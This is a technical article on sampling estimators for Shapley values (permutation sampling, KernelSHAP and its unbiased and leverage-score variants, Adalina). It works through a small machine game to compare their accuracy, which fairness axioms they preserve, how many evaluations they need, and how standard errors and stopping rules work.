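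The R package fastshap draws samples separately for each feature by default. Its documentation uses a random forest trained on Titanic passengers to predict the survival of an invented third-class passenger. The prediction is 13.1%, against an average of 38.2%, so the credits of the five features should sum to −0.2506. With 300 draws per feature, they sum to −0.2455. The package also offers complete walks, which give the right total, but separate draws take less computation when only a few features are of interest.

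Separate orders slightly narrow the gap between the estimates for B and C but do not restore symmetry. With shared orders, an order that credits B never credits C, which pushes their estimates apart. At m = 100, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.35 with shared orders and 0.32 with separate ones.

Linearity fails when each game gets its own sample of orders. One example is the sum v + v, the machine job done twice, for which B's exact credit is 2. Suppose someone estimates B's credit for v + v from one sample of m orders, and B's credit for each copy of v from its own fresh sample of the same size. The first estimate has a variance of 4 × 5/m, and the other two have 5/m each. The difference between the estimated credit for the sum and the sum of the two estimated credits therefore has a variance of 30/m, or a standard deviation of 0.55 at m = 100.

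| Who shares the orders | Deviation | SD at m = 100 | SD at m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players and all games | Symmetry: B's credit minus C's | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| All games, but not the players | Efficiency: total credit minus 6 | 0.42 | 0.042 |
| All players, but not the games | Linearity: B's credit for v + v minus B's two credits for v | 0.55 | 0.055 |

A program's estimates can also break linearity, even with the same random seed for every game, if its sampling adapts to the game. For example, a program that stops when its estimates look precise enough may stop after 100 orders for v, 300 for w and 250 for v + w, so the three sets of estimates no longer use the same orders.

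The method that Zhou and colleagues propose adapts in two ways. It spends its next evaluation on the training example whose estimate is currently the least reliable for its size, and it uses earlier results to decide which sizes of predecessor set to draw more often. As a result, it loses both efficiency and linearity. Zhou and colleagues leave efficiency out of their fairness conditions because they regard it as unsuited to machine learning, and linearity because they consider only one game at a time. That is reasonable for ranking training examples, but less so for explaining a prediction, where users expect the credits to add up to the number the model produced. The estimator that Liu and colleagues designed also adapts, using a first batch of coalitions to choose both the distribution for the second batch and an approximation of the game.

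*Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (1999) considers rules that are efficient and monotonic, give null players no credit, and base each player's credit only on that player's own marginal contributions. It proves that these rules are exactly the random-order values, which are linear. An adaptive method that uses complete walks and keeps the first three properties but is not linear must therefore break the fourth, so a player's credit can change even when none of their own marginal contributions has changed. For example, if a program decides when to stop based on how much B's contributions vary, a change in those contributions can change how many orders the program uses, and therefore A's estimate.

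### The deviations vanish, but exact ties become rarer

Whatever the design, the axiom deviations disappear in the limit if the estimates are consistent. Let Δ be the largest absolute error among all the estimates involved, for all n players and for each game in question. The exact values satisfy every axiom, so subtracting the exact equation from the estimated one leaves only errors:

- Efficiency: the total misses v(N) − v(∅) by the sum of n errors, which is at most nΔ.
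- Symmetry: if φ_i = φ_j, the two estimates differ by the difference of two errors, at most 2Δ.
- Null and dummy players: the estimate misses the required amount by a single error, at most Δ.
- Linearity: φ̂_i(av + bw) misses a·φ̂_i(v) + b·φ̂_i(w) by at most (1 + |a| + |b|)Δ.

There are finitely many players and games, so if each estimate converges to its exact value, Δ converges to zero, and so does every deviation. The deviations shrink at least as fast as the errors. The proof doesn't use orders, so it holds for any consistent estimator.

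Zhou and colleagues build such allowances into the axioms. In their version of symmetry, the estimates of two players with equal Shapley values may differ by up to (ε₁|φ_i| + ε₂) + (ε₁|φ_j| + ε₂). This is the 2Δ bound with a tolerance that grows with the size of the value. They call a set of estimates probably approximately fair if it satisfies all their relaxed axioms simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

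Small deviations in one game do not imply small errors, as the two orders that gave A nothing have shown. But small deviations in all unanimity games do. Within a set T, the shares q_i(T) sum to 1 and so average 1/|T|. If no two of them differ by more than η, none can be further than η from 1/|T|. The formula for the error then gives

|φ̂_i − φ_i| ≤ η · Σ_{T ∋ i} |c_T|.

This is an approximate version of the uniqueness theorem. For A in the machine game, the absolute values of the weights add up to 18, so if every such gap in a sample is below 0.01, the estimate of A's value is off by less than 0.18.

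The estimates for B and C can converge without ever becoming permanently equal. After one order, they are equal with probability 2/3, because in two thirds of the orders A gets the 6 and both operators get nothing. The probability of exact equality is about 0.07 after 100 orders and about 0.007 after 10,000.

B's lead is the number of orders that credited B minus the number that credited C. Each new order raises the lead by 1 with probability 1/6, lowers it by 1 with probability 1/6, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The lead is therefore a random walk, with a standard deviation of √(m/3) after m orders, or 5.8 after 100 orders and 58 after 10,000. The probability that the lead is exactly zero is about 0.69/√m, so ties become less likely as m grows. The difference in credit is 6/m times the lead, so its typical size shrinks even though the typical lead grows.

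Testing symmetry by checking whether two estimates are identical will therefore turn up more violations as the sample grows. A sensible test allows a difference of a few standard errors. Rankings have the same problem. After 10,000 orders, a list sorted by estimated credit puts one of B and C strictly above the other more than 99% of the time, and either is equally likely to come first.

By contrast, when two players' exact values differ, sampling more orders makes a wrong ranking less likely. A contributes at least as much as B to every coalition that contains neither of them, and more to some. A's exact value is 3 higher than B's, but a single order still ranks B above A with probability 1/6. After 100 orders, the standard deviation of the estimated difference is only 0.46, so a wrong ranking is very unlikely.

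### Correcting the total

Users notice a wrong total more easily than a broken symmetry, and several programs correct it afterwards. Suppose each player has their own single order, and A and B both happen to get 6 while C and D get nothing. The total is 12 instead of 6. Three simple corrections give:

| Correction | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal amounts | 4.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
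| Rescaling | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion to variance | 3.3 | 4.3 | −1.7 | 0 |
| Exact values | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Spreading the difference equally shifts D's credit by 1.5, even though D is a null player and had no part in the error. At m = 100, D's credit under this correction has a standard deviation of 0.11. The corrected estimates remain linear if the games use the same sampled orders, because the missing total is linear in the game. Equal spreading also improves accuracy. If the total is off by e, the correction reduces the sum of the squared errors by exactly e²/n. In the table, that sum falls from 30 to 21.

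Rescaling multiplies every estimate by the same factor, here 6/12, so that the total comes out right. Null players still get zero, but dummy players can get the wrong credit. If D brings 2 of their own money to the game, the estimates are 6, 6, 0 and 2, and the correct total is 8. The factor is now 8/14, so D gets 1.14 despite contributing 2 in every order. Rescaling also breaks linearity, because the credits for the parts of a game no longer add up to the credits for the whole. Rescaling the two parts separately gives D 0 from the machine game and 2 from the money, which add up to 2 rather than 1.14.

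Rescaling can even prevent convergence. If a prediction equals the baseline, the credits should sum to zero, though individual features may have large credits that cancel, such as 0.2 and −0.2. The scaling factor is then zero divided by the sampled total, so every credit becomes zero at any sample size. Whenever the sampled total is zero, the factor is undefined. In the machine game with one order per player, the sampled total is zero 23% of the time.

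The Python library SHAP avoids both problems in its sampling explainer, which estimates each feature from separate draws. It shares out the missing total in proportion to how much each feature's marginal contributions varied. The R package copied this technique, and fastshap's *R/explain.R* contains the formula. Let e be the missing total and let u_i be feature i's sample variance, scaled so that the largest is one million. Feature i's credit then changes by

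e · u_i / (1 + Σ_j u_j).

The changes add up to slightly less than e, leaving a gap less than a millionth the size of the original. A null player's contributions have no variance, so its credit stays at zero. A dummy player whose contributions do not vary in the sample also keeps its exact credit.

These weights also make statistical sense, because the estimates with the largest variance are the most likely source of the error. With separate orders in the example, the expected sum of squared errors at m = 100 is 0.18. Dividing the correction equally among the players lowers this to 0.135, and dividing it in proportion to the true variances lowers it to 0.117. In practice the program has to estimate the variances from the same draws, so a player whose rare contributions never came up in the sample has an estimated variance of zero and receives no correction.

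This correction also breaks linearity. In the machine game, D's contributions don't vary, so D bears none of the missing total. If we add a second game in which D's contributions vary, D bears part of the combined game's whole missing total, including the part from the machine game. As the table shows, C can also get negative credit in a game where C never lowers the worth.

A correct total is weak evidence that the individual credits are accurate. In the Titanic example, fastshap gave the passenger's age a credit of −0.033 in the uncorrected run. In a second run, with a different random seed and the correction applied, the credits summed to exactly the right total, but the credit for age was −0.013.

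SHAP's permutation explainer needs no correction. It goes through each order completely, forwards and then backwards, and the credits from each pass add up to the right total. *Permutation explainer*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, notes that the total is therefore exact however few model evaluations the user allows.

For separate draws, a correction can in principle satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom together. It splits the missing total into the parts that come from each unanimity game, then shares each part among the members of that game's set. But this requires the weights c_T, which are enough to calculate each player's exact Shapley value by dividing each c_T by |T| and adding the results over the sets T that contain the player.

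When we know which players are interchangeable, as with two identical training examples, we can also restore symmetry by averaging their estimates, which leaves the total unchanged. Averaging the estimates of B and C from the three shared draws turns 4, 2, 0 and 0 into the exact values 4, 1, 1 and 0. By the uniqueness theorem, a repair that leaves any game wrong must break another axiom, in this case linearity. Suppose B brings 1 of their own money. B and C are no longer interchangeable, so the repair does not apply, and the same draws give B 3 and C 0. Repairing the machine game first and then adding the money gives B 2 and C 1.

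The repair also depends on knowing which players are interchangeable. If this isn't known in advance, confirming that two of 20 players contribute equally to every coalition means comparing 262,144 pairs of worths, which takes half as many evaluations as computing the exact values of all 20 players.

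## What changes when coalitions are sampled instead of orders?

When permutation sampling walks through an order of arrival, each coalition it evaluates helps to estimate the values of only two players, the one who has just arrived and the one who comes next. Wang and Jia (2023) argue in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* that this is why permutation sampling needs so many evaluations in theory. Coalition sampling draws coalitions instead of orders, evaluates each one once, and uses the result to estimate the values of all n players. The best-known method of this kind, KernelSHAP, is often more accurate than permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations, and its estimates always add up to the correct total, but it no longer gives null players exactly zero.

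### The Shapley value as a least-squares fit

In an additive game, each player i brings a fixed amount x_i, and a coalition is worth the sum of its members' amounts. Most games are not additive, but we can look for the additive game that comes closest. Define the misfit of a set of amounts x as

M(x) = Σ_T w(|T|) · [ v(T) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈T} x_i ]², with w(t) = 1 / [ C(n, t) · t · (n − t) ],

where T runs over all coalitions except ∅ and N, and C(n, t) is the number of coalitions of size t. Among all x that sum to v(N) − v(∅), exactly one has the smallest misfit, and it consists of the Shapley values. Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published this result in 1988, and Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give a short modern proof.

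The result follows from multiplying out the squares. Because the weights depend only on coalition size, the terms that are quadratic in x reduce to (1/n)·Σ x_i² plus a multiple of (Σ x_i)², which is constant because the total is fixed. At the minimum, x_i − x_j therefore equals n times the difference between the total weighted worth of the coalitions that contain i but not j and that of the coalitions that contain j but not i. Rearranging the coalition formula for the Shapley value gives the same expression for φ_i − φ_j. Since the x_i and the φ_i also have the same total, x_i = φ_i for every i.

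In the game with machine owner A, operators B and C, and bystander D, the weight is 1/12 for coalitions of size 1 or 3 and 1/24 for those of size 2. The Shapley values 4, 1, 1 and 0 have a misfit of 3, because the additive game credits A alone with 4 when A alone earns nothing, and makes similar errors elsewhere. An equal split has a misfit of 5.25. In any game, a division x with the right total satisfies

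M(x) = M(φ) + (1/n) · Σ_i (x_i − φ_i)²,

so a division that fits almost as well as the Shapley values must also be close to them.

### KernelSHAP on a sample

Computing the misfit takes all 2^n worths. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, replaces it with a sample:

1. Evaluate v(∅) and v(N), which fix the total.
2. Draw K coalitions, each with probability proportional to its weight w.
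3. Evaluate the sampled coalitions.
4. Among all x with the right total, find the one with the smallest sum of squared errors on the sampled coalitions.

The last step uses no weights because coalitions with larger weights already come up more often.

This method can give badly wrong values when the sample is very small. Suppose the three draws are {A}, {B} and {C}, each worth 0. The only division that fits these draws and adds up to 6 gives A, B and C nothing and D all 6.

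*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) used the law of large numbers to show that the estimates are consistent, but left open whether they are biased and how fast they converge. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) answered both questions. Unless the game is additive, the error multiplied by √K approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. The typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, as in permutation sampling. In an additive game, the estimates are exact as soon as the sample determines a unique fit.

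Mayer and Wüthrich give an explicit formula for the variance of their limit. For a coalition T, let the residual r(T) be v(T) − v(∅) minus the sum of the Shapley values of T's members, and let [i ∈ T] be 1 if i belongs to T and 0 otherwise. Let h = 2·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 11/3 for four players. Player i's variance per sampled coalition is h² times the average of r(T)² · ([i ∈ T] − |T|/n)² over random draws of T. For player D, this gives 5.5. In their own four-player test, with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size, they found that the formula matched the observed spread even at K = 256, the smallest size they tried.

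They also explain why nobody can call the original KernelSHAP unbiased. Some samples have no unique best fit. If every draw is {A, B, C}, any division that gives A, B and C a total of 6 fits perfectly, so the estimate is undefined, and so is its average over all samples. A tie-breaking rule makes the average defined but not correct. For example, Musco and Witter choose the division with the smallest sum of squares, which with a single draw gives D 1.05 on average instead of 0. Covert and Lee found negligible bias at ordinary sample sizes in their experiments, as did Mayer and Wüthrich.

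### The unbiased version

KernelSHAP's fit depends on two averages over the sample. The first measures how often each pair of players appears together, and the second measures the worths of the coalitions that include each player. Covert and Lee observed that the first average does not depend on v, so its exact value can be used and only the second has to be estimated from the sample. The resulting estimates are linear in the sampled worths, which makes them unbiased as well as consistent.

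Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, reduced the calculation to a weighted sum. They first rewrote the Shapley value itself as

φ_i = v₀(N)/n + Σ_T μ(|T|) · v₀(T) · ( [i ∈ T] − |T|/n ),

where v₀(T) = v(T) − v(∅), T again runs over all coalitions except ∅ and N, and μ(t) = n·w(t). They then proved that unbiased KernelSHAP is the sampled version of this sum. For coalitions T_1, …, T_K drawn from KernelSHAP's distribution, it is

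φ̂_i = v₀(N)/n + (h/K) · Σ_{k=1}^{K} v₀(T_k) · ( [i ∈ T_k] − |T_k|/n ).

Everyone starts with an equal share of the total. Each sampled coalition with a positive worth then raises the credit of its members and lowers that of everyone else. If a coalition T has t of the n players, the brackets add up to t − n·(t/n) = 0 across all players. The increases and decreases therefore cancel, and the credits add up to the correct total for any sample.

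Suppose K = 1 and the coalition drawn is {A, B, C}, which is worth 6. Each player starts with 6/4 = 1.5. The factor h·v₀(T) is 22, so A, B and C each gain 22 × 1/4 = 5.5, while D loses 22 × 3/4 = 16.5. The estimates are 7, 7, 7 and −15. They add up to 6, but D gets −15 even though it is a null player, whose Shapley value is 0.

D's credit averages to zero over all 14 coalitions that can be sampled only because terms such as those for {A, B} and {A, B, D} offset one another. A walk in which D arrives just after A and B evaluates both coalitions and subtracts one worth from the other, but a sample of coalitions may include only one of them. D's variance is 39 per coalition, so its standard error at K = 100 is 0.62, whereas permutation sampling gives exactly 0.

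A fair comparison should give each method the same number of evaluations. Once v(∅) and v(N) are known, an order of four players takes three evaluations, so 100 orders take as many evaluations as 300 coalitions. The table below shows the standard deviations with 300 evaluations, where those for the original KernelSHAP come from the large-sample formula. The last column is the square root of the expected sum of squared errors.

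| Estimator, 300 evaluations | A | B and C, each | D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Original KernelSHAP | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

The original KernelSHAP is the most accurate of the three overall, even though it is the only biased one. Covert and Lee, who recommend the original, found a much larger gap between the two versions of KernelSHAP in practice. On four data sets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same mean squared error.

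Liu and colleagues explain the gap by how each method uses the sampled worths. The unbiased version uses them unadjusted, so a coalition worth 6 changes every credit a lot, even if its members' Shapley values add up to 6. Least squares in effect subtracts the best additive fit first, so only the residuals add noise. In the machine game, {A, B, C} has a residual of 0 because the Shapley values of A, B and C add up to its worth of 6. Drawing that coalition sent D to −15 in the unbiased version, but in a large sample it adds almost no error to the original least-squares version.

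In 2019, before unbiased KernelSHAP, Jia and colleagues proposed a related group-testing estimator for valuing training data. It draws coalitions from the same distribution as KernelSHAP, estimates φ_i − φ_j for every pair of players, and then searches for credits that match these differences and the total. If v(∅) = 0, the estimated differences equal the differences between the unbiased KernelSHAP estimates, so those estimates always solve the search problem.

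Every evaluation can in principle be used for all players, but Wang and Jia point out that a coalition containing both i and j, or neither, contributes nothing to the estimate of the difference between their values. With 1,000 players, only 13% of the sampled coalitions contain exactly one of a given pair.

### Which coalition sizes to draw

KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions most often. With 100 players, 19.5% of its draws have size 1 or 99. Lundberg and Lee chose this distribution because it matches the weights in the misfit. Any other distribution that can produce every coalition also works if the fit is reweighted to correct for the difference.

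Musco and Witter chose their sampling probabilities with leverage scores, a standard tool for solving large regression problems from a sample of their rows. A row's leverage score measures how strongly its fitted value depends on its own data. Rows with high scores contain information that other rows can't replace, so a sample should include them more often. Calculating the scores usually means going through the whole matrix, which has 2^n − 2 rows here. But Musco and Witter proved that, once the total is fixed, a coalition of size t has a score of 1/C(n, t). The scores for each size add up to 1, so all sizes from 1 to n − 1 should be equally likely. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a size at random and then a coalition of that size. With 100 players, about 2% of draws have size 1 or 99.

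On eight data sets with tree models, whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the average error of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. On the Communities data set, with ten evaluations per feature, the mean squared error relative to the size of the true values was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The optimised version and Leverage SHAP both pair each coalition with its complement and avoid drawing the same coalition twice, which accounts for much of their improvement over plain KernelSHAP.

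*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers both methods with a single theory and proposes a compromise between their distributions. The compromise draws a coalition of size t from n players with probability proportional to 1/√(t(n − t)), the geometric mean of the other two distributions. With 100 players, 7% of the coalitions drawn have size 1 or 99.

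Li, Yu and Low (2026) proved in *Adalina* that this compromise gives the best worst-case guarantee for the unbiased estimator when we know only a limit on the size of v's worths. Under this distribution, one unit of worth moves the vector of n estimates by the same distance whichever coalition is drawn. Small and large coalitions have too much influence when all coalition sizes are equally likely, and medium-sized ones have too much under KernelSHAP's distribution.

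Their own method, Adalina, keeps this distribution and subtracts the average of the sampled worths from each worth before applying the unbiased formula. Subtracting a constant from every worth changes no player's Shapley value, but it can reduce the noise considerably. In the machine game, the sum of the four players' variances per coalition falls from 134 to 82. Adalina also stores only a few numbers per player, whereas a least-squares fit needs a table with a row and a column for each player.

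Subtracting an amount that depends on the coalition can reduce the variance further. Li and colleagues proved that subtracting any function of coalition size also leaves the average estimate unchanged. In the machine game, subtracting 1.5 for each member, an equal share of the 6, lowers the variance to 55. Subtracting each member's own Shapley value, which is roughly what least squares does, lowers it to 36. Permutation sampling has a variance of 54 on the same scale. These results agree with Li and colleagues' experiments, in which Adalina did well for many semivalues, but a version of unbiased KernelSHAP that subtracts a multiple of coalition size could be much more accurate for the Shapley value.

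Adalina is slightly biased because the average it subtracts comes from the same sample. Each expected estimate lies 1/K of the way from the exact value to an equal split. For A at K = 100, the expected estimate is 3.975 instead of 4. Multiplying the estimates' deviations from an equal split by K/(K − 1) would remove the bias.

### How many evaluations are enough in theory

Most of the proofs use Jia and colleagues' measure of error, a single distance for all players (the ℓ₂ norm). They concern the number of evaluations needed to keep this distance below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every game whose worths lie between −C and C, where C does not grow with n.

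For permutation sampling, the formula of Jia and colleagues gives a count of order (n²/ε²)·log(n/δ). For coalition sampling, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, put the best count then known at order (n/ε²)·log(n/δ). Li and colleagues removed the remaining dependence on log n by treating the error as a single vector instead of going player by player. With the compromise distribution, it is enough to take

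K ≥ (4nD·C²/ε²) · ln(2/δ), where D = [ Σ_{t=1}^{n−1} 1/√(t(n − t)) ]².

D approaches π² from below as n grows, so the count is proportional to n. With either of the other two distributions, a sum like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) replaces D and grows like log n.

For 1,000 training examples, worths between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the published formulas give:

| Estimator | Growth in n | Evaluations for n = 1,000 |
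|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | n² log n | 2.1 billion |
| Unbiased, all sizes equally likely | n log n | about 180 million |
| Unbiased, KernelSHAP's distribution | n log n | about 20 million |
| Unbiased, compromise distribution | n | 14 million |
| Adalina | n | about 150 million |

These are upper limits from proofs, so the actual errors may rank differently. Adalina has a larger count than the unbiased estimator it improves on because its proof has to allow for the estimated average, which makes the constant larger. The assumption about C also affects the ranking. Chen and colleagues constructed a game in which the compromise distribution does worse than equally likely sizes by a factor of √n. Li and colleagues reply that their theorem does not cover this game because its worths grow in proportion to n.

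Leverage SHAP has a different kind of guarantee because its estimates come from a least-squares fit. Musco and Witter proved that on the order of n·log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) evaluations give a misfit of at most (1 + ε) times the minimum, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is a relative excess, not a distance. The formula for M(x) then implies that the squared distance from the Shapley values is at most ε·n·M(φ), or 12ε in the machine game. The guarantee is therefore weaker the further the game is from additive, and the errors in their experiments also grew as the additive fit got worse. If the worths lie between 0 and 1, n·M(φ) is at most h, which grows like 2·log n, so keeping the distance below a fixed limit again takes on the order of n log n evaluations.

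*PolySHAP* (2026) improves the fit by adding terms for groups of players. The guarantee still holds, with the number of terms in place of n.

The gap between n² and n depends on the game. Consider one with an even number of players, where a coalition is worth 1 if its size is odd and 0 if its size is even. Each arriving player raises or lowers the worth by 1, so each player's marginal contribution has a variance of 1. After m orders, the expected squared distance is n/m, or about n²/K for K evaluations, so permutation sampling does need on the order of n² evaluations for this game.

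Suppose that adding a player never lowers the worth and all worths lie between 0 and 1. The marginal contributions in any order are then non-negative and add up to at most 1, so their squares also add up to at most 1. The expected squared distance after m orders is therefore at most 1/m, or about n/K, which grows with n at the same rate as for coalition sampling. Li and colleagues' inequality for vectors turns this bound into a guarantee. For the 1,000 training examples, about 1,500 orders are enough. That takes 1.5 million evaluations instead of 2.1 billion, fewer than any method in the table needs.

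Test accuracy usually, but not always, rises as training data are added, so many data-valuation games are closer to the second case than to the first. This may be why several studies, as Wang and Jia report, found no clear advantage for the group-testing estimator over permutation sampling, even though group testing needs fewer evaluations in theory. Wang and Jia similarly explain that permutation sampling measures marginal contributions directly, which keeps the variance low when n is small.

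Least-squares methods have a clear advantage in recent tests. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) compared eleven estimators on eight games with 14 to 101 players, using about 100 evaluations per player. Permutation sampling's mean squared error was about 3 to 16 times that of Leverage SHAP, a least-squares method, across the eight games. Part of this advantage comes from pairing coalitions with their complements. The paper's own method, which fits more than an additive game, did even better in most of the games.

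The total for a group can have a large error even when the distance for the whole vector is small. Lee, Tang and colleagues note that the summed estimates of s players can be off by as much as √s times the distance. If a supplier owns 500 of the 1,000 examples, a distance of 0.1 allows an error of up to 2.2 in the supplier's total, although the whole data set is worth at most 1. Shrinking ε enough to rule this out would make the number of evaluations grow like n² again, so the researchers developed a method that estimates the group's total directly.

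### Which axioms survive a finite sample

Once the coalitions are drawn, the estimates of unbiased KernelSHAP, original KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP are fixed linear functions of the worths, so they satisfy linearity exactly if all games share the same coalitions. Adalina adapts to the game but also satisfies linearity, because the average it subtracts is linear in the worths. Covert and Lee mention that the SHAP library's KernelSHAP can also penalise the absolute size of the credits, which favours explanations with few features. With this penalty, the estimates are no longer linear.

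Symmetry usually fails, as in permutation sampling, because the sample may contain {A, B} but not {A, C}. After 300 evaluations, the difference between the estimates for B and C has a standard deviation of 0.66 with unbiased KernelSHAP, 0.35 with permutation sampling, and 0.16 with original KernelSHAP.

Some samples of coalitions preserve symmetry. The SHAP library evaluates every coalition of a given size if the budget is large enough, starting with the smallest and largest sizes. Suppose it stops after sizes 1 and 3 in the machine game. The weighted fit to these eight coalitions gives A 3.75 and B, C and D 0.75 each. B and C get equal credit, the total is 6, and the method is linear, but D, the null player, gets as much as the operators. In coalitions of these sizes, D is indistinguishable from B and C, since A earns 6 with any two of the others and nothing alone. D differs from them only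 in coalitions of size 2, where A and D together earn nothing.

If a sample includes every coalition of each size it covers, its estimates satisfy efficiency, linearity and symmetry. By the uniqueness theorem, they must then violate the null-player axiom unless they equal the exact values in every game. Estimates from an ordinary random sample of coalitions violate both symmetry and the null-player axiom.

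Another family of estimators also gives up efficiency. The stratified estimator in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023), known as stratified SVARM, estimates the average worth of the coalitions of each size that contain player i, and of those that do not. It computes the averages for the smallest and largest sizes exactly and samples the rest. The estimates are unbiased, but the players' averages are based on different numbers of draws, so the estimates need not add up to the worth of the full coalition. If the sampled coalitions of size 2 in the machine game are {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {C, D}, the estimates are 4, 2, 1 and −0.5, which add up to 6.5.

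In the table below, "exact" means the axiom holds for every sample, and "limit" means the deviation vanishes only as the sample grows. The linearity column applies when all games share the same draws, and the KernelSHAP rows apply when the penalty is off.

| Estimator | Efficiency | Symmetry | Linearity | Null player | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, orders shared by all players | exact | limit | exact | exact | yes |
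| Permutation sampling, separate orders for each player | limit | limit | exact | exact | yes |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP (SHAP-IQ for single players) | exact | limit | exact | limit | yes |
| Original KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP | exact | limit | exact | limit | no |
| Adalina | exact | limit | exact | limit | no |
| Stratified SVARM | limit | limit | exact | limit | yes |

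## How many samples are enough, and how can fewer suffice?

The formulas for how many orders to sample require a variance or a range, which users seldom know in advance. Users can estimate the variance from the sample, then use it to calculate standard errors and confidence intervals and to decide when to stop sampling. Better ways of drawing the orders can also lower the variance, so fewer orders are enough.

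### Standard errors from the sample

After m independent orders, player i has m marginal contributions x_1, …, x_m, whose mean is the estimate φ̂_i. Their sample variance is

s_i² = Σ_j (x_j − φ̂_i)² / (m − 1),

and the standard error of the estimate is s_i/√m. Suppose 100 random orders of the machine game credit A 64 times, B 20 times and C 16 times:

| Player | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval for this player alone | 95% intervals for all four together |
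|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.84 | 0.29 | 3.27 to 4.41 | 3.12 to 4.56 |
| B | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.73 to 1.67 | 0.60 to 1.80 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.53 to 1.39 | 0.41 to 1.51 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses the union bound. Each player gets a quarter of the 5% failure probability, so the multiplier on the standard errors is 2.50 instead of 1.96. It grows slowly with the number of players, to 3.48 for 100 and 4.06 for 1,000.

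D's standard error of zero is correct, because D is a null player. But a standard error can also be zero because the sample included none of a player's rare contributions, as in the 1,000-player unanimity game.

KernelSHAP has no separate list of contributions for each player, so its standard errors must be estimated another way. Covert and Lee run several small independent batches alongside the main calculation, measure the variance of their estimates, and scale it down in proportion to the sample size. If estimates from batches of 1,000 coalitions have a certain variance, an estimate from 10,000 should have a tenth of it. Mayer and Wüthrich later derived a large-sample formula that lets a program estimate the variance from the main sample instead.

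### When to stop

The simplest plan is to run a small pilot, use it to calculate how many orders the target accuracy needs, and then draw that many. To bring all four errors in the example below 0.1 with 95% confidence, the pilot above gives an estimate of (2.50 × 2.89/0.1)², or about 5,200 orders. With the true variance of 8, it would be about 5,000. Both figures are higher than the 3,600 in the earlier table because splitting the failure probability equally wastes a share on D, whose estimate is never wrong.

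Covert and Lee propose stopping when the largest standard error is below a fraction t, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates. This rule needs no target in the units of the game. In the pilot, the ratio is 0.29/3.84, or 7.5%. Standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√m, so reaching 1% should take about 5,700 orders. Covert and Lee found that such forecasts of the required sample size were too high on average but improved as the sample grew.

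The rule fails when all players have the same value. The gap between the estimates is then pure noise and shrinks as fast as the standard errors, so their ratio never settles below 1%. A program therefore also needs a fixed limit on the error or the number of evaluations.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) warn in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that ordinary tests are not valid if sampling continues until a result becomes significant. Suppose a program compares B and C at ten evenly spaced points during sampling, testing at the 5% level each time, and stops at the first significant difference. It has about a 19% chance of wrongly reporting a difference.

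One remedy is to divide the allowed failure probability δ among the checks. If the k-th check uses δ/(k(k + 1)), the total is at most δ however many checks there are. With checks after 100, 200, 400 orders and so on, the seventh comes at 6,400 orders, and its margin of error for a single player is 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. Goldwasser and Hooker instead use a sequential test, which compares how likely the data are under each hypothesis and has thresholds designed for continual checking.

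*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) constructs confidence intervals that hold simultaneously at every sample size, so a user can stop sampling at any time. In its example, seven people share a ride along one street and divide the cost. After 1,252 of the 5,040 possible orders, the intervals show with high confidence who has the largest Shapley value. With only seven players, 128 evaluations of the cost would give the exact values, so the example illustrates how the method works more than how much computation it saves.

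### Ranking two players

Someone who only wants to know which player is most valuable can often stop much sooner. In the pilot, A's interval starts at 3.12 and B's ends at 1.80, so 100 orders are enough to show that A comes first. For this reason, *SHAP@k* (2023) argues against rules that require a narrow interval for every feature. In the paper's example, one feature's estimate is far above the others, but its variance is also high, so such a rule keeps sampling it long after its place in the top four is clear.

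For a close comparison, the relevant error is that of the difference between the two estimates. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, build their method on its variance per round of sampling,

σ_{ij}² = σ_i² + σ_j² − 2·Cov(X_i, X_j),

where X_i and X_j are the two players' marginal contributions in the same round. For B and C with shared orders, the covariance is −1, so the variance of the difference is 5 + 5 + 2 = 12. The easiest way to estimate it is to subtract C's contribution from B's in each order and take the standard error of those differences. In the pilot, B leads by 0.24 with a standard error of 0.36, which is no evidence that B is worth more.

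Complete walks generally make the covariances negative. The credits in each order have a fixed total, so when one player gets more, the others together get less. Averaged over all pairs of players, sharing the orders raises the variance of a difference by a factor of n/(n − 1). The increase is a third with four players and about 1% with 100, which is small given that separate contributions need about twice as many evaluations.

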